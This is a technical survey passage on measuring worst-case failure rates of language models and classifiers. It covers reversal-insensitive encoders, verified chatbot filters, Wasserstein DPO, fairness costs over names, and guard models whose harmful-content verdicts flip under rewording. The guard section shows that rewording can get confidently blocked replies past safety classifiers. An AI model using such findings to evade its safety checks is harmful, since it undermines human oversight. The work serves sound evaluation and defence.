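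An encoder can pass this test and still give a poor transport cost. Suppose the translation is at distance 0.20 from the original and 0.21 from the altered version, and the two English versions are 0.03 apart. The encoder passes, but the distance from the original to its reversal is less than a sixth of the distance to its translation.

These results suggest that a one-word reversal has a lower transport cost in a longer text, as one would expect if the rest of the text contributes most of the vector. Koomullil's long passages look different. Their gap of 0.39 requires the nearest meaning-changing edit to lie at a cosine distance of at least 0.195, or a similarity of at most about 0.80. That is a very large shift for a changed word or two in 110 tokens, when "not" moved the 44-word sentence by only 0.02. GPT-5 may have rewritten much more of each passage than one attribute or name. If so,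 the pilot shows that extensive changes of meaning have a higher transport cost than paraphrases in long passages, but it does not establish the transport cost of a minimal reversal.

### Training encoders to register reversals

Further training can teach an encoder to move reversals farther away, but it may make the encoder worse at other things. Truong and colleagues trained MPNet further on 248,000 examples, each with a sentence, a negated version to push away and a hedged version ("I will probably go to school") to pull closer. In the global warming example, this lowered the similarity to the "hoax" sentence from 0.81 to 0.39 and raised the similarity to the "no doubt" sentence from 0.78 to 0.85, which puts the two in the right order by a wide margin.

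On NevIR, a test in which an encoder must rank two documents correctly for two contrasting queries, the score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%. Guessing gives 25%. The average over 56 general datasets changed little, from 58.79 to 57.14, but the score for retrieval (finding relevant documents) fell from 43.10 to 35.75. More training data made both the gains and the losses larger.

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports the same trade-off in four other encoders. Ralev, Baral and colleagues trained each encoder once on ordinary search data and once on a mixture in which 19% of the examples were near-copies with a negation, swapped roles or a changed spatial relation. On search tasks that the encoders had not trained on, the mixture lowered the quality of the top ten results by 8% to 9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one, GTE-ModernBERT-base.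 The mixture moved negations and spatial changes clearly farther from the originals, but it did not separate swapped roles well. Each training run took only about four minutes, so longer training might change the balance.

Ralev and colleagues explain the trade-off by geometry. A search encoder has to place a text near everything it mentions, and the simplest way to do so is roughly to add up the vectors of its parts. A sum does not depend on order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" end up in nearly the same place. They got better results with a small transformer that reads the whole table of similarities between the two texts' tokens. It rejected most near-copies, whereas MaxSim, which averages each token's best match, scored them as almost identical.

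A tester who wants a transport cost can accept worse search results. The cost of rewordings matters more, but the loss there may be modest, since the agreement of Truong and colleagues' encoder with human similarity ratings fell only from 80.28 to 77.49. It is more worrying that their training pulls hedged sentences towards the original. This may further lower the transport cost of weakening an obligation, which was among the changes that the drift guard handled worst.

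Cao keeps the encoder fixed and multiplies each coordinate of its vectors by a weight. The weights are larger for coordinates that contribute more, on average, to making a sentence's paraphrase more similar to it than its negation. On SemAntoNeg, a test with antonyms and double negatives where guessing gives 33%, weights learned from 200 examples raised the average accuracy of eight encoders from 59% to 74%. Weights learned on simple negations raised it by only 2.4 points. Frias similarly found that repairs worked on texts like those used to develop them and much less well on others.

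### Which error cosine distance makes

Cosine distance makes both errors at once when a failure depends on thorough rewording, because it puts the negation closer to the original prompt than it puts the paraphrase. The effect on the reported rate depends on how the tester grades the altered prompts. For the polar bear sentences, the encoder gte-base puts the paraphrase at a distance of 0.18 and the negation at 0.06. Suppose 100 prompts have these same distances, and a model answers each prompt and its negation correctly but fails on every paraphrase.

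A radius of 0.018 is enough to move 10% of the prompts to their paraphrases, so the worst-case failure rate over these variants is 10%. If the tester grades the negated prompts against the old answers, each one is counted as a failure at a third of the transport cost, and the reported rate is 30%. All of those failures are false, and the worst case includes none of the paraphrases that do cause failures. With correct grading, the 10% is accurate for this ball, but the same radius would have allowed three times as many paraphrases if their transport cost had been as low as that of the negations.

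Giving reversals of meaning too low a transport cost is the more general of the two errors. It affects single-word changes that reverse an instruction, change a dose or weaken a duty, and it probably gets worse in longer texts. Giving harmless changes too high a cost is mostly a problem for full restatements, especially of short prompts. A good encoder usually gives changes in punctuation, capitals or single synonyms a lower cost than a negation or a different name. Cosine distance is a reasonable choice for these small changes if a limit per text excludes larger ones.

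## Regions of embedding space that contain few sentences

The balls described so far contain distributions over texts. When a system makes its decision from a sentence embedding, a tester can instead use a ball of distributions over embedding vectors, where a prompt can move to any vector. This makes the mathematics much easier. If a classifier labels a vector $v$ by the sign of $w\cdot v+b$, the distance from $v$ to the nearest vector with the other label is $|w\cdot v+b|/\|w\|$. For a neural network, a program can search for a failure by following the gradient of the score.

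Most vectors are not the embedding of any text. For example, many encoders scale every embedding to length one. With such an encoder, if two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the point halfway between their embeddings has length $\sqrt{(1+0.8)/2}\approx 0.95$, so no text produces it. But a ball centered on one embedding and large enough to include the other also includes this midpoint.

Every failing text has a failing embedding, so the nearest failing vector is never farther away than the nearest failing text. At any radius, the worst-case failure rate is therefore at least as high over vectors as over texts, and it can be much higher. Suppose each of 100 prompts is 0.05 from the nearest failing vector and 0.40 from the nearest failing text. At a radius of 0.02, the worst-case rate is 40% over vectors (0.02/0.05) and 5% over texts (0.02/0.40).

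The system must also accept arbitrary vectors as input, as a classifier on top of an encoder does. A language model that reads tokens gives no reply to an arbitrary sentence embedding, so its failure set is undefined for such vectors.

### Two filters for a chatbot

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of embedding space and the sentences it is meant to represent. They studied it in filters, small classifiers that check each message before a language model answers it.

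One filter must recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, because some laws forbid chatbots to mislead people about this. Its dataset has 6,800 messages, half of which call for disclosure. The other filter must recognise medical questions so that the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. Its dataset has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 others. In the main experiments, a two-layer network labels each sentence from a vector of 30 numbers that represents it. The network labelled 93.6% of the identity test set and 94.5% of the medical test set correctly.

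A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every vector in a region. Casadio and colleagues report three measures:

- Verifiability is the share of regions for which the proof succeeds.
- Generalisability is the share of altered sentences whose embeddings fall inside at least one region.
- Embedding error is the share of regions that contain the embedding of a sentence from the wrong class.

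### Cubes and boxes

The simplest region is a cube around the embedding of one sentence, in which each coordinate may differ from the centre by up to a fixed amount. The alternative is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the sentence and several altered versions of it. The researchers made six versions of "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" by, for example, dropping a word, repeating a word or adding "not" (which still leaves a question about identity), so the box encloses seven points. They call such boxes semantic subspaces.

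They also rotate the coordinates first, so that the axes follow the directions in which the points spread most. For example, if the points lie along the diagonal of a square, an upright box around them has to cover the whole square, while a rotated box can be a thin strip.

The table gives results for the sentences that each filter has to catch. The verifier, ERAN, uses approximations, so it fails to verify some true statements. The boxes in the third row enclose word-level changes for the identity questions and machine-written rewordings for the medical ones.

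| Regions | Identity: proved | Identity: altered sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Rotated boxes around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box for the whole class, trimmed to exclude the other class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

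It is easy to prove that every vector in a small cube of embedding space gets the right label, but such a cube contains almost no new sentences. Large cubes contain many, but the proofs fail because a single wrongly labelled vector is enough to defeat them, and in 30 dimensions, making a cube ten times wider multiplies its volume by $10^{30}$. A failed proof leaves open whether any sentence in the cube gets the wrong label.

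The word-level boxes have about the same average volume as the large cubes, so their advantage comes from their shape. Marabou, a more precise verifier, proved 1.79% of the identity regions when they were large cubes and 11.69% when they were boxes. For the medical questions, it proved 37.96% and 61.57%.

Proving that cubes around questions contain no failures also bounds the worst-case failure rate. If the transport cost is the largest change in any one coordinate, a question whose cube of half-width $h$ is proved free of failures is at least $h$ from a failure. The worst-case rate at radius $r$ is therefore at most the share of questions without a proof plus $r/h$. For the medical questions at a radius of 0.001, the small cubes give a bound of 2.14% + 20% = 22.1%, and the large cubes, with Marabou's proofs, give 62.04% + 2% = 64.0%. At a radius of 0.01, the small cubes give no useful bound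 and the large ones give 82.0%.

The limit of 22.1% is valid for texts as well as vectors, but it applies to a tiny ball, of radius 0.001. Only 10 of 11,209 altered medical questions fell inside any small cube, so even a typing error nearly always has a transport cost above 0.005. Within this ball, therefore, at most about a fifth of the questions can be given a typing error, and all of those count as failures in the limit.

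The generalisability figures overstate how well the regions generalise. They include regions for which the proof failed, and the altered sentences come from the same questions as the regions, partly through the same kinds of edit. The figures show that boxes around known questions contain more small variations of those questions, but a new user's question may be far from every box.

### Training on the worst vectors

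Casadio and colleagues then trained the classifier on the worst vector that a search could find in each region. With Marabou, the share of proved boxes rose from 11.69% to 45.12% for the identity questions and from 61.57% to 82.24% for the medical ones, while test accuracy fell by about one percentage point. When they instead added the altered sentences to the training data, the identity figure stayed almost unchanged at 11.30% and the medical one fell to 38.22%.

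This training corrects labels on vectors that messages may never produce, but it seems to help with real messages too. In a later experiment, the filter trained this way caught 94.7% of altered identity questions, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary filter. However, only 81.3% of its alarms were correct, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary filter.

The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the 22-million-parameter encoder that produces the embedding, so they do not bound how far a typing error moves the embedding. Extending them to a language model is not feasible for now, since the best verifier that Casadio and colleagues discuss handles networks with only tens of millions of parameters.

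### Wrong sentences inside a proved region

In the later experiment, the researchers drew each box around up to 16 altered versions of a sentence, some written by the language model Vicuna, after removing versions whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. After training on these boxes, they used Marabou to verify 21.89% of the identity boxes and 73.47% of the medical ones. The verified boxes contained 21.65% and 70.60% of the altered sentences, respectively.

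Like a certified radius, a proof that a filter treats every point in a region the same way guarantees a mistake if the region contains a sentence of the wrong kind. For example, altering "Are you a chump?" produced "You a chump", which fell inside a region where the filter was proved to classify everything as a question about being a machine, so the filter is certain to misclassify it.

Embedding errors were rare in the experiment, with 3 among the 3,400 identity boxes and none among the medical ones. However, the counts change with the classifier, so they seem to cover only proved boxes. About 744 identity boxes were proved, which would make the error rate about 0.4%.

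The true figure is probably higher still, because the test checks only for altered versions of sentences that began in the wrong class. Rewording a sentence from the right class can also move it out of that class. Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity but still helps to define the box. Two annotators judged that only 78% and 70% of Vicuna's rewordings of the identity dataset kept the right label.

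The tasks also don't include the hardest edits, which reverse a sentence's meaning. Adding "not" rarely changes whether a message asks about identity, and the researchers left negation out of the medical variants because it made the labels ambiguous. Encoders often place a sentence with the opposite meaning closer to the original than they place a paraphrase, so a filter that had to tell "safe" from "unsafe" would probably have a much larger embedding error.

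The choice of encoder also matters. With a larger encoder based on GPT, the boxes around the same kinds of sentences had more than $10^{50}$ times the volume, and Marabou verified only 11.63% of the identity boxes and 24.92% of the medical ones.

### Wasserstein DPO

Two training methods from 2025 use Wasserstein balls for language models without assigning a cost to pairs of texts. Both build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on examples that each contain a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response people preferred. The loss is low when the model has raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the other, compared with a reference model.

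*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduced Wasserstein DPO, in which the ball contains distributions over complete examples $z$, each made up of a prompt, responses and a label. The theory allows any metric between examples, so it does not specify the transport cost of rewording a prompt, replacing a response or flipping the label.

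The algorithm replaces the ball with a penalty. If a small shift $\delta$ moves an example, the loss $l$ changes by about $\nabla_z l\cdot\delta$. When the average squared length of the shifts is at most $\rho^2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average increase to

$$\rho\sqrt{E\big[\|\nabla_z l(z)\|_2^2\big]},$$

and shifts proportional to the gradients reach this limit. Xu and colleagues therefore add this term to the ordinary loss. In practice, then, the ground metric is the Euclidean distance. Text has no gradient, so the distance is between vectors that represent the text.

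The approximation holds for a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, so it describes very small shifts. If the vectors are token embeddings, each token is a fixed distance from its nearest neighbor, and a small enough shift never reaches a different text. The penalty measures how sensitive the loss is around each example, which is useful for training but gives little information about the failure rate on reworded prompts.

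The reported gains from Wasserstein DPO are real, but they do not clearly come from moving examples. On an instruction-following test, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.55 with DPO, 0.62 with Wasserstein DPO, and 0.74 with a Kullback–Leibler version that only reweights the existing examples. Dong (2026), in the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists the last two as one application, which uses either a Wasserstein or a Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood around the preference data.

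### Transporting a single number

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces each example to its preference gap $\xi$, the model's implied reward for the preferred response minus its reward for the other. In the paper's Stackelberg game, the first player chooses the model, and the second responds with the worst distribution of gaps. The transport cost of moving a gap from $\xi$ to $\xi'$ is $|\xi-\xi'|$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\xi})$.

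If the gaps can take any value, the worst-case average loss in a ball of radius $\epsilon$ equals the ordinary average loss plus $\epsilon$. The slope of the loss is never steeper than 1, so the Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound rules out a larger increase. Moving a tiny share of the examples very far can bring the increase arbitrarily close to $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, one example in 10,000 could move by 100, to a gap at which the model is almost certain to prefer the rejected response.

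The added $\epsilon$ is the same for every model, so using this ball alone selects the same model as ordinary DPO. Chu and colleagues also restrict the gaps to an interval around the observed values, which does make a difference. Suppose every gap is 1, the interval runs from −1 to 3, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The worst case moves 5% of the examples to −1, where the loss is higher by 1, so the average loss rises by 0.05 instead of 0.1.

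With the interval in place, the method finds the worst distribution by approximating the loss with a few straight lines, and uses the resulting weights to guide training. For Mistral-7B, the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's, corrected for length, was 19.76% at radius 0 and 23.20% at 0.05. It was highest at 0.01 and lower at 0.1 than at 0.05. At radius 0.05, using seven lines instead of six lowered the share from 23.20% to 19.05%. This drop is larger than the gain from raising the radius from 0 to 0.05, so the evidence for any particular radius is weak.

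A ball of gaps is easy to work with because a gap is one number, but we can't tell which texts the ball covers, because two unrelated prompts with the same gap are at distance zero. If the gap changed by at most $L$ per unit of some cost on text, then a text ball of radius $r$ would fit inside a gap ball of radius $Lr$, but $L$ is very hard to find for a current language model. Chu and colleagues say their guarantee applies to noisy preference data and moderate shifts during training, but not to adversarial prompts.

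### Keeping the worst case on real texts

The interval of gaps is a restricted support, which limits where the worst case may put its probability. For prompts, the natural restriction is to the embeddings of real texts. This cannot raise the worst-case rate, because it only removes places the worst case can move probability to. It also makes the result easier to act on, since every failure in the worst case is then a prompt that someone could type and a developer could inspect.

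Finding the worst-case text is hard, even given a vector on which the model fails. Usually no text has that vector as its embedding, and when one does, there is no general way to recover it. A program can search for the text with the nearest embedding, but that text may have a much higher transport cost than the vector, and the model may handle it correctly.

Searching through texts directly is slow because their number grows so quickly with the number of replaced tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants with one replaced token and about 475 billion with two. A tester can try every variant only for very small changes and has to use a partial search for larger ones. For a classifier on top of an encoder, the true worst-case failure rate over texts then lies between the rate found by that search and the upper bound proved over vectors.

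Even a perfect search over texts would include strings of random characters, since these have embeddings too. A tester who cares about plausible prompts has to exclude such strings separately, for example by giving them an infinite transport cost. The simplest way is to write a finite list of acceptable variants for each prompt and restrict the worst case to them. Sorting the prompts by their distance to failure then gives the exact worst-case rate for these lists. Adding more variants can raise this rate but not lower it.

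## A learned cost that treats names as interchangeable

The earlier sections use existing costs, but a tester can instead decide which changes should not matter for a task and fit a cost that assigns them zero cost. *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) does this for people's names. The work is older and its classifier is tiny, a network with one hidden layer that labels single words as positive or negative, but it compares a learned transport cost with the Euclidean distance on the same text task.

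### Removing the directions in which names differ

The method, SenSR for short, comes from research on fairness, where one goal is for a system to treat similar people alike. *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) cites an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. SenSR automates the search for such differences by letting a worst-case distribution change the name.

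The classifier receives each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Its training words have a clear sentiment, such as "smart" and "anxiety". It never sees a name in training, but every name has a vector, so it gives names a sentiment too. Yurochkin and colleagues wanted all names to get the same score. They built the cost in three steps:

1. They took the vectors of about 11,000 baby names from New York City and subtracted the average.
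2. They found the 50 directions along which these vectors vary most.
3. To compare two words, they removed the part of the difference that lies along those directions and squared the length of what remained.

If $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the 50 directions and $I$ is the identity matrix, the cost is

$$c(x,x')=\|(I-P)(x-x')\|^2.$$

Consider an invented two-dimensional example in which names differ mostly in the first coordinate. Two names have the vectors (1, 0.2) and (5, 0.3), and "awful" has (1, −3). The squared Euclidean distance from the first name is 16.01 to the other name and 10.24 to "awful". Removing the first coordinate changes these distances to 0.01 and 10.24.

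Training then alternates between two steps. For each training word, the first step searches for the vector that the network handles worst. The search can move freely along the 50 directions but only slightly in all the others, where movement has a high transport cost. The second step trains the network to give that vector the word's original label, because changing the label has infinite cost. The network therefore has to classify "smart" as positive even after a large shift in the directions that separate one name from another.

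### The Euclidean and learned costs compared

Yurochkin and colleagues tested the classifiers on 94 names, 49 typical of white Americans and 45 typical of African Americans. A name's score is the logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives to "positive", and the gap between two groups is the difference between their average scores. To test something other than names, they also compared "Let's go get Italian food" with "Let's go get Mexican food", representing each sentence by the average of its word vectors. All figures are averages over ten runs.

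| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Worst case, Euclidean cost | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Worst case, learned cost (baby names) | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Worst case, learned cost (the 94 test names) | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| Ordinary, name directions deleted first | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |

A race gap of 7.01 means the odds differ by a factor of about 1,100. Training with the Euclidean cost reduces that factor to about 48, and training with the cost learned from baby names reduces it to 1.35. Accuracy hardly differs, so a test on ordinary words would not have revealed these differences in the race gap.

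The last row shows that the free directions do not account for the whole improvement. Even a classifier that never receives the 50 directions has a gender gap of 1.99. Only 32 of the test names were among the baby names, and the test names also differ in ways that the 50 directions miss. SenSR probably does better because its budget also covers small moves in the remaining directions.

These figures are gaps in scores, and they compare classifiers trained in different ways. They do not give the worst-case failure rate of one fixed classifier under two costs. Part of the difference may also come from the radius, which has different units under each cost.

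### Free movement in a ball of radius zero

Letting the worst case move any distance along the free directions helps in training but is a problem when measuring a failure rate. Take a linear classifier that labels a vector by the sign of $w\cdot v+b$. If $w$ has even a tiny component along a free direction, the worst case can move every word far enough to flip its label at zero transport cost, so the worst-case failure rate over vectors is 100% at radius zero. Real names differ by limited amounts, and the classifier might give all of them the same label.

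A tester can avoid this by making swaps free only between names on a finite list. As with free changes of capital letters, the worst-case rate at radius zero is then the share of prompts on which the model fails for at least one name on the list.

Giving name swaps zero transport cost is also wrong for some tasks. It makes sense for sentiment, but "When was Marie Curie born?" has a different answer from "When was Pierre Curie born?"

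### Fitting a cost from labelled pairs

SenSR is one case of a more general recipe. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start with a set $\mathcal M$ of pairs that should be close and a set $\mathcal N$ of pairs that should be far apart. They look for a matrix $\Lambda$ of weights for the distance $d_\Lambda(x,x')=\sqrt{(x-x')^T\Lambda(x-x')}$, and choose it by solving

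$$\min_\Lambda \sum_{\mathcal M} d_\Lambda^2(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\mathcal N} d_\Lambda^2(x,x')\ge 1.$$

This shrinks the distance between similar pairs while keeping dissimilar pairs apart. Without the constraint, the best choice would be $\Lambda=0$, which gives every change zero transport cost.

Their analysis of logistic regression, a linear classifier with a coefficient $\beta_i$ for each input, also explains why cheap directions make a classifier ignore them. If $\Lambda$ is diagonal and the cost is $d_\Lambda$, the worst-case average loss at radius $\delta$ equals the ordinary average loss plus

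$$\delta\sqrt{\sum_i \beta_i^2/\Lambda_{ii}}.$$

A single coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of $\delta$ if its input has weight 1, and $10\delta$ if the weight is 0.01. The penalty grows without limit as the weight approaches zero, so training pushes that coefficient to zero.

On six small tabular datasets, none of them text, the fitted cost always gave a lower test loss than standard regularized logistic regression, and it gave higher accuracy on four. Each dataset had 20 to 150 training examples.

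The recipe can understate a model's failure rate. Blanchet and colleagues describe the aim as giving "relatively high transportation costs" to moves that substantially affect performance. In training, this keeps the worst case from using up the radius on unrealistic examples. In testing, it also gives a high cost to harmless changes that make the model fail. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts correctly but fails on 20 of them when a user types them in lower case. With a cost of 1 for lower case, a radius of 0.1 gives a worst-case failure rate of 10%. If the tester fits the cost to the model's errors and lower case gets a cost of 4, the rate drops to 2.5%, even though the model and its failures haven't changed.

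The experiments avoid the worst form of this because they define pairs by the correct label, not by the model's behaviour. Two nearby examples count as similar if they have the same label and different if they don't. For a language model, the equivalent is to decide, before running the model, whether the same response is right for both texts. Comparing two models also requires the same transport cost for both, or the one with more failures may get a less demanding ball.

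Taking similar pairs from near neighbours would also leave out many full paraphrases of a text, which often start far from the original, so training would not pull them closer.

Pairs can also have wrong labels. *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) fits the cost with robust optimization to keep it from depending too heavily on doubtful pairs. The textbook-style account in *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) includes a variant that uses triplets, which only require judging which of two texts is closer to the original. People may find this easier than deciding whether two texts are similar.

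Suppose the fitted cost differs from the ideal one by at most $\eta$ for every pair of texts. Any transport plan with cost $r$ under one then has cost at most $r+\eta$ under the other. The worst case moves the prompts closest to a failure first, so the failure rate rises no faster at larger radii than at smaller ones. The two worst-case rates at radius $r$ therefore differ by at most a factor of $1+\eta/r$. An error of 0.01 changes the rate by at most 10% at a radius of 0.1, but it can double the rate at a radius of 0.01.

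Yurochkin and colleagues prove a related bound for the average loss, which also weakens as the radius shrinks. Their proof assumes that the loss changes by at most a constant times the distance. For two inputs at distance zero, this assumes that the classifier already treats them alike, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

### Costs from a causal model

Changing only a person's name or gender leaves their other attributes unchanged, even though some of those may depend on gender. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, derive the cost from equations that describe how each attribute arises from its causes and an unobserved personal factor.

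In their example, gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Education equals gender plus a personal factor, and income equals gender plus twice the education plus another personal factor. A man with education 1 and income 1 must have personal factors of 0 and −2. His counterfactual twin, a woman with the same factors, has education 0 and income −2. The twins' differences in education and income add up to 4. The causal cost compares only the personal factors, so it is zero.

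The causal cost also corrects for knock-on effects. Raising the man's educational factor by 0.05 raises his education by 0.05 and his income by 0.10. These changes total 0.15, but the causal cost is 0.05.

For linear equations and many common losses, Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the worst-case average loss equals the average loss when each person is replaced by the twin on which the model's loss is highest, plus a penalty proportional to the radius. At radius zero only the first term remains, as it does when swaps within a list of names are free.

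On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, a classifier trained the ordinary way gave 22% of people a different label from their twin. Training against small shifts lowered this to 16% when the shifts were measured with the ordinary distance, and to 1% with the causal cost, while accuracy fell from 68% to 66%. The tradeoff was much worse on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, where only 2% of people had a different label from their twin to begin with and eliminating these differences lowered accuracy by six points.

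Both tests used tables with a few columns and a causal graph from earlier work. Text has no comparable equations. The twin of a cover letter would be the letter the same applicant would have written if they had been another gender, perhaps with different jobs and phrasing, and a tester would have to trust a model to write it. Swapping pronouns in a biography is a much cruder substitute.

### Changes outside the learned set

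The two learned costs in the SenSR table show that a cost can fit its examples too closely. Taking the free directions from the 94 test names gave the smallest gaps on those names, but the cuisine gap was 1.11, almost five times as large as when the directions came from the baby names. Yurochkin and colleagues call this "fairness over-fitting". The repairs to cosine distance that failed on instructions written by another author had a similar weakness.

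Yurochkin and Sun repeated the experiment on a harder task, detecting toxic comments from vectors computed by BERT. They used 50 identity words, such as "gay" and "straight", fitted the cost to a random 25, and tested with all 50. After ordinary training, 62.1% of comments kept the same label under every swap. SenSR raised this to 72.9%, and their new method, which directly penalizes changes in the output, raised it to 77.3%.

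If the right label is the same for all 50 versions of a comment, a classifier whose label varies between them must be wrong on at least one. With free swaps among the 50 words, the worst-case failure rate at radius zero is therefore at least 37.9% after ordinary training, 27.1% with SenSR and 22.7% with the new method. A ball built from the learned cost might miss some of these failures, because half of the words weren't used to fit it. But the results don't separate the words used in fitting from the others, so some of the remaining failures may involve words that the cost did cover.

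When the cost had to cover only swapped pronouns in short biographies, consistency was already 94.2% without SenSR and rose to 97.6% with it.

Names still affect current language models, by an amount that depends on the task. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark on recognizing mock politeness, renamed the characters in 508 questions and kept the dialogue and plot. The accuracy of four models fell by between 3.54 and 9.74 percentage points on average, while that of a model trained for the task did not fall. The researchers first removed 17 questions because the answer depended on the name or because they could not resolve a problem with the renaming, so even here names were not fully interchangeable.

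In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between two first names to fill a blank. Over 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, more typically white and less typically male. This bias in choosing names need not make a model fail when a user supplies the name.

Other results are weaker. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) reports that 14 models gave six employee profiles an average rating of 4.22, and 4.21 after the gender of names and pronouns was swapped. An average can hide shifts in opposite directions, and a worst-case analysis would focus on the profiles whose ratings changed most.

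*Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares résumé summaries written for different names with summaries written for the same name under different random seeds. Changing the name reduced the overlap in wording slightly more than changing the seed did. Without this baseline, a tester who tries 50 names on a model that answers at random may find a failure simply because they made 50 attempts.

Setting the cost of name swaps to zero leaves the cost of typing errors and rewordings roughly unchanged. A tester can add zero-cost directions for other single-word swaps in the same way, but a paraphrase changes many words at once and has no fixed direction, so giving it zero cost requires judging each pair of texts.

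## Rewordings judged to keep the same meaning

A tester can make a paraphrase free by asking a judge, either a person or a language model, whether two texts mean the same thing. The transport cost is then

$$c(x,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the judge accepts } y \text{ as a rewording of } x,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the judge is always right, this transport cost avoids both errors. It is zero for a full restatement of "Withhold the study drug", and it does not allow a change to "Administer the study drug".

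If accepted rewordings have zero transport cost and all other changes have infinite cost, the radius has no effect, as under a similarity limit for each text. The worst-case failure rate is the share of prompts on which the model fails either as written or in an accepted rewording. If a model fails on 2 of 100 prompts as written, and on a rewording of 13 others, the rate is 15% whether the radius is 0 or 1,000.

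*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's "reliable capability" as the share of questions it answers correctly in every accepted wording. The worst-case failure rate is one minus that share.

### Guard models that change their verdict

A guard model is a classifier that checks a language model's reply for harmful content. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how often such a classifier changes its label when the reply is worded differently. The texts that move here are replies, not prompts. They proceeded as follows:

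1. The small language model Qwen 1.5 4B replied to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech.
2. The same model rephrased each reply, with an instruction to preserve "its original meaning and tone".
3. The same model then acted as judge. Its instructions were to be strict and to watch for negations, and Pinneri and Louizos dropped every version it rejected.
4. A guard model gave each remaining version a probability of being safe. A score of at least 0.5 counts as the label "safe".

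The label flip rate is the share of replies for which at least one accepted rewording gets a different label from the original. If all versions of a reply deserve the same label, a guard that flips must be wrong on at least one of them. The flip rate is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate, which also includes replies that the guard labels wrongly in every version.

The table gives the flip rates for six guard models, grouped by the score of the original reply.

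| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The first column is the most worrying, because each of those flips lets through a reply the guard had confidently blocked. Few replies probably fell into this group, though, given round figures like 50% and 75%.

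Pinneri and Louizos summarize each guard by the unweighted average of its flip rates on confidently safe, ambiguous and confidently unsafe replies, which is 44.5% for LLaMA Guard 8B. A worst-case failure rate has to weight these groups by how many replies they contain. If 95 of 100 replies were confidently safe, 3 ambiguous and 2 confidently unsafe, this guard's weighted flip rate would be 3.7%.

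Grouping can also mislead when scores are rescaled. Rescaling ShieldGemma's scores, a step called temperature scaling, cut the flip rate in the ambiguous group from 50% to 3%, but only by moving replies between groups. Pinneri and Louizos prove that this rescaling cannot change any label at a threshold of 0.5, so the overall flip rate stays the same.

They also wrote two sets of rewordings by hand, one of refusals and one of expressions of agreement. LLaMA Guard 8B gave the refusal "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average safety score of 0.976, close to the 0.999 of the standard refusal. But averaging over prompts hides a difference of 0.988, almost the whole scale, between the two scores after one prompt.

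### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every version of a reply the same score. For each set of rewordings with scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$, they computed a target $\hat p$ and minimized

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|p_i-\hat p|.$$

The choice of training target mattered. Suppose five versions of an unsafe reply get safety scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.51, so training towards it would teach the guard to call all five safe. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target based on how the scores are skewed. When a few high scores skew the set, as here, they use the 25th percentile, which is 0.2. When a few low scores skew it, they use the 75th, and when the set is balanced, roughly the 40th.

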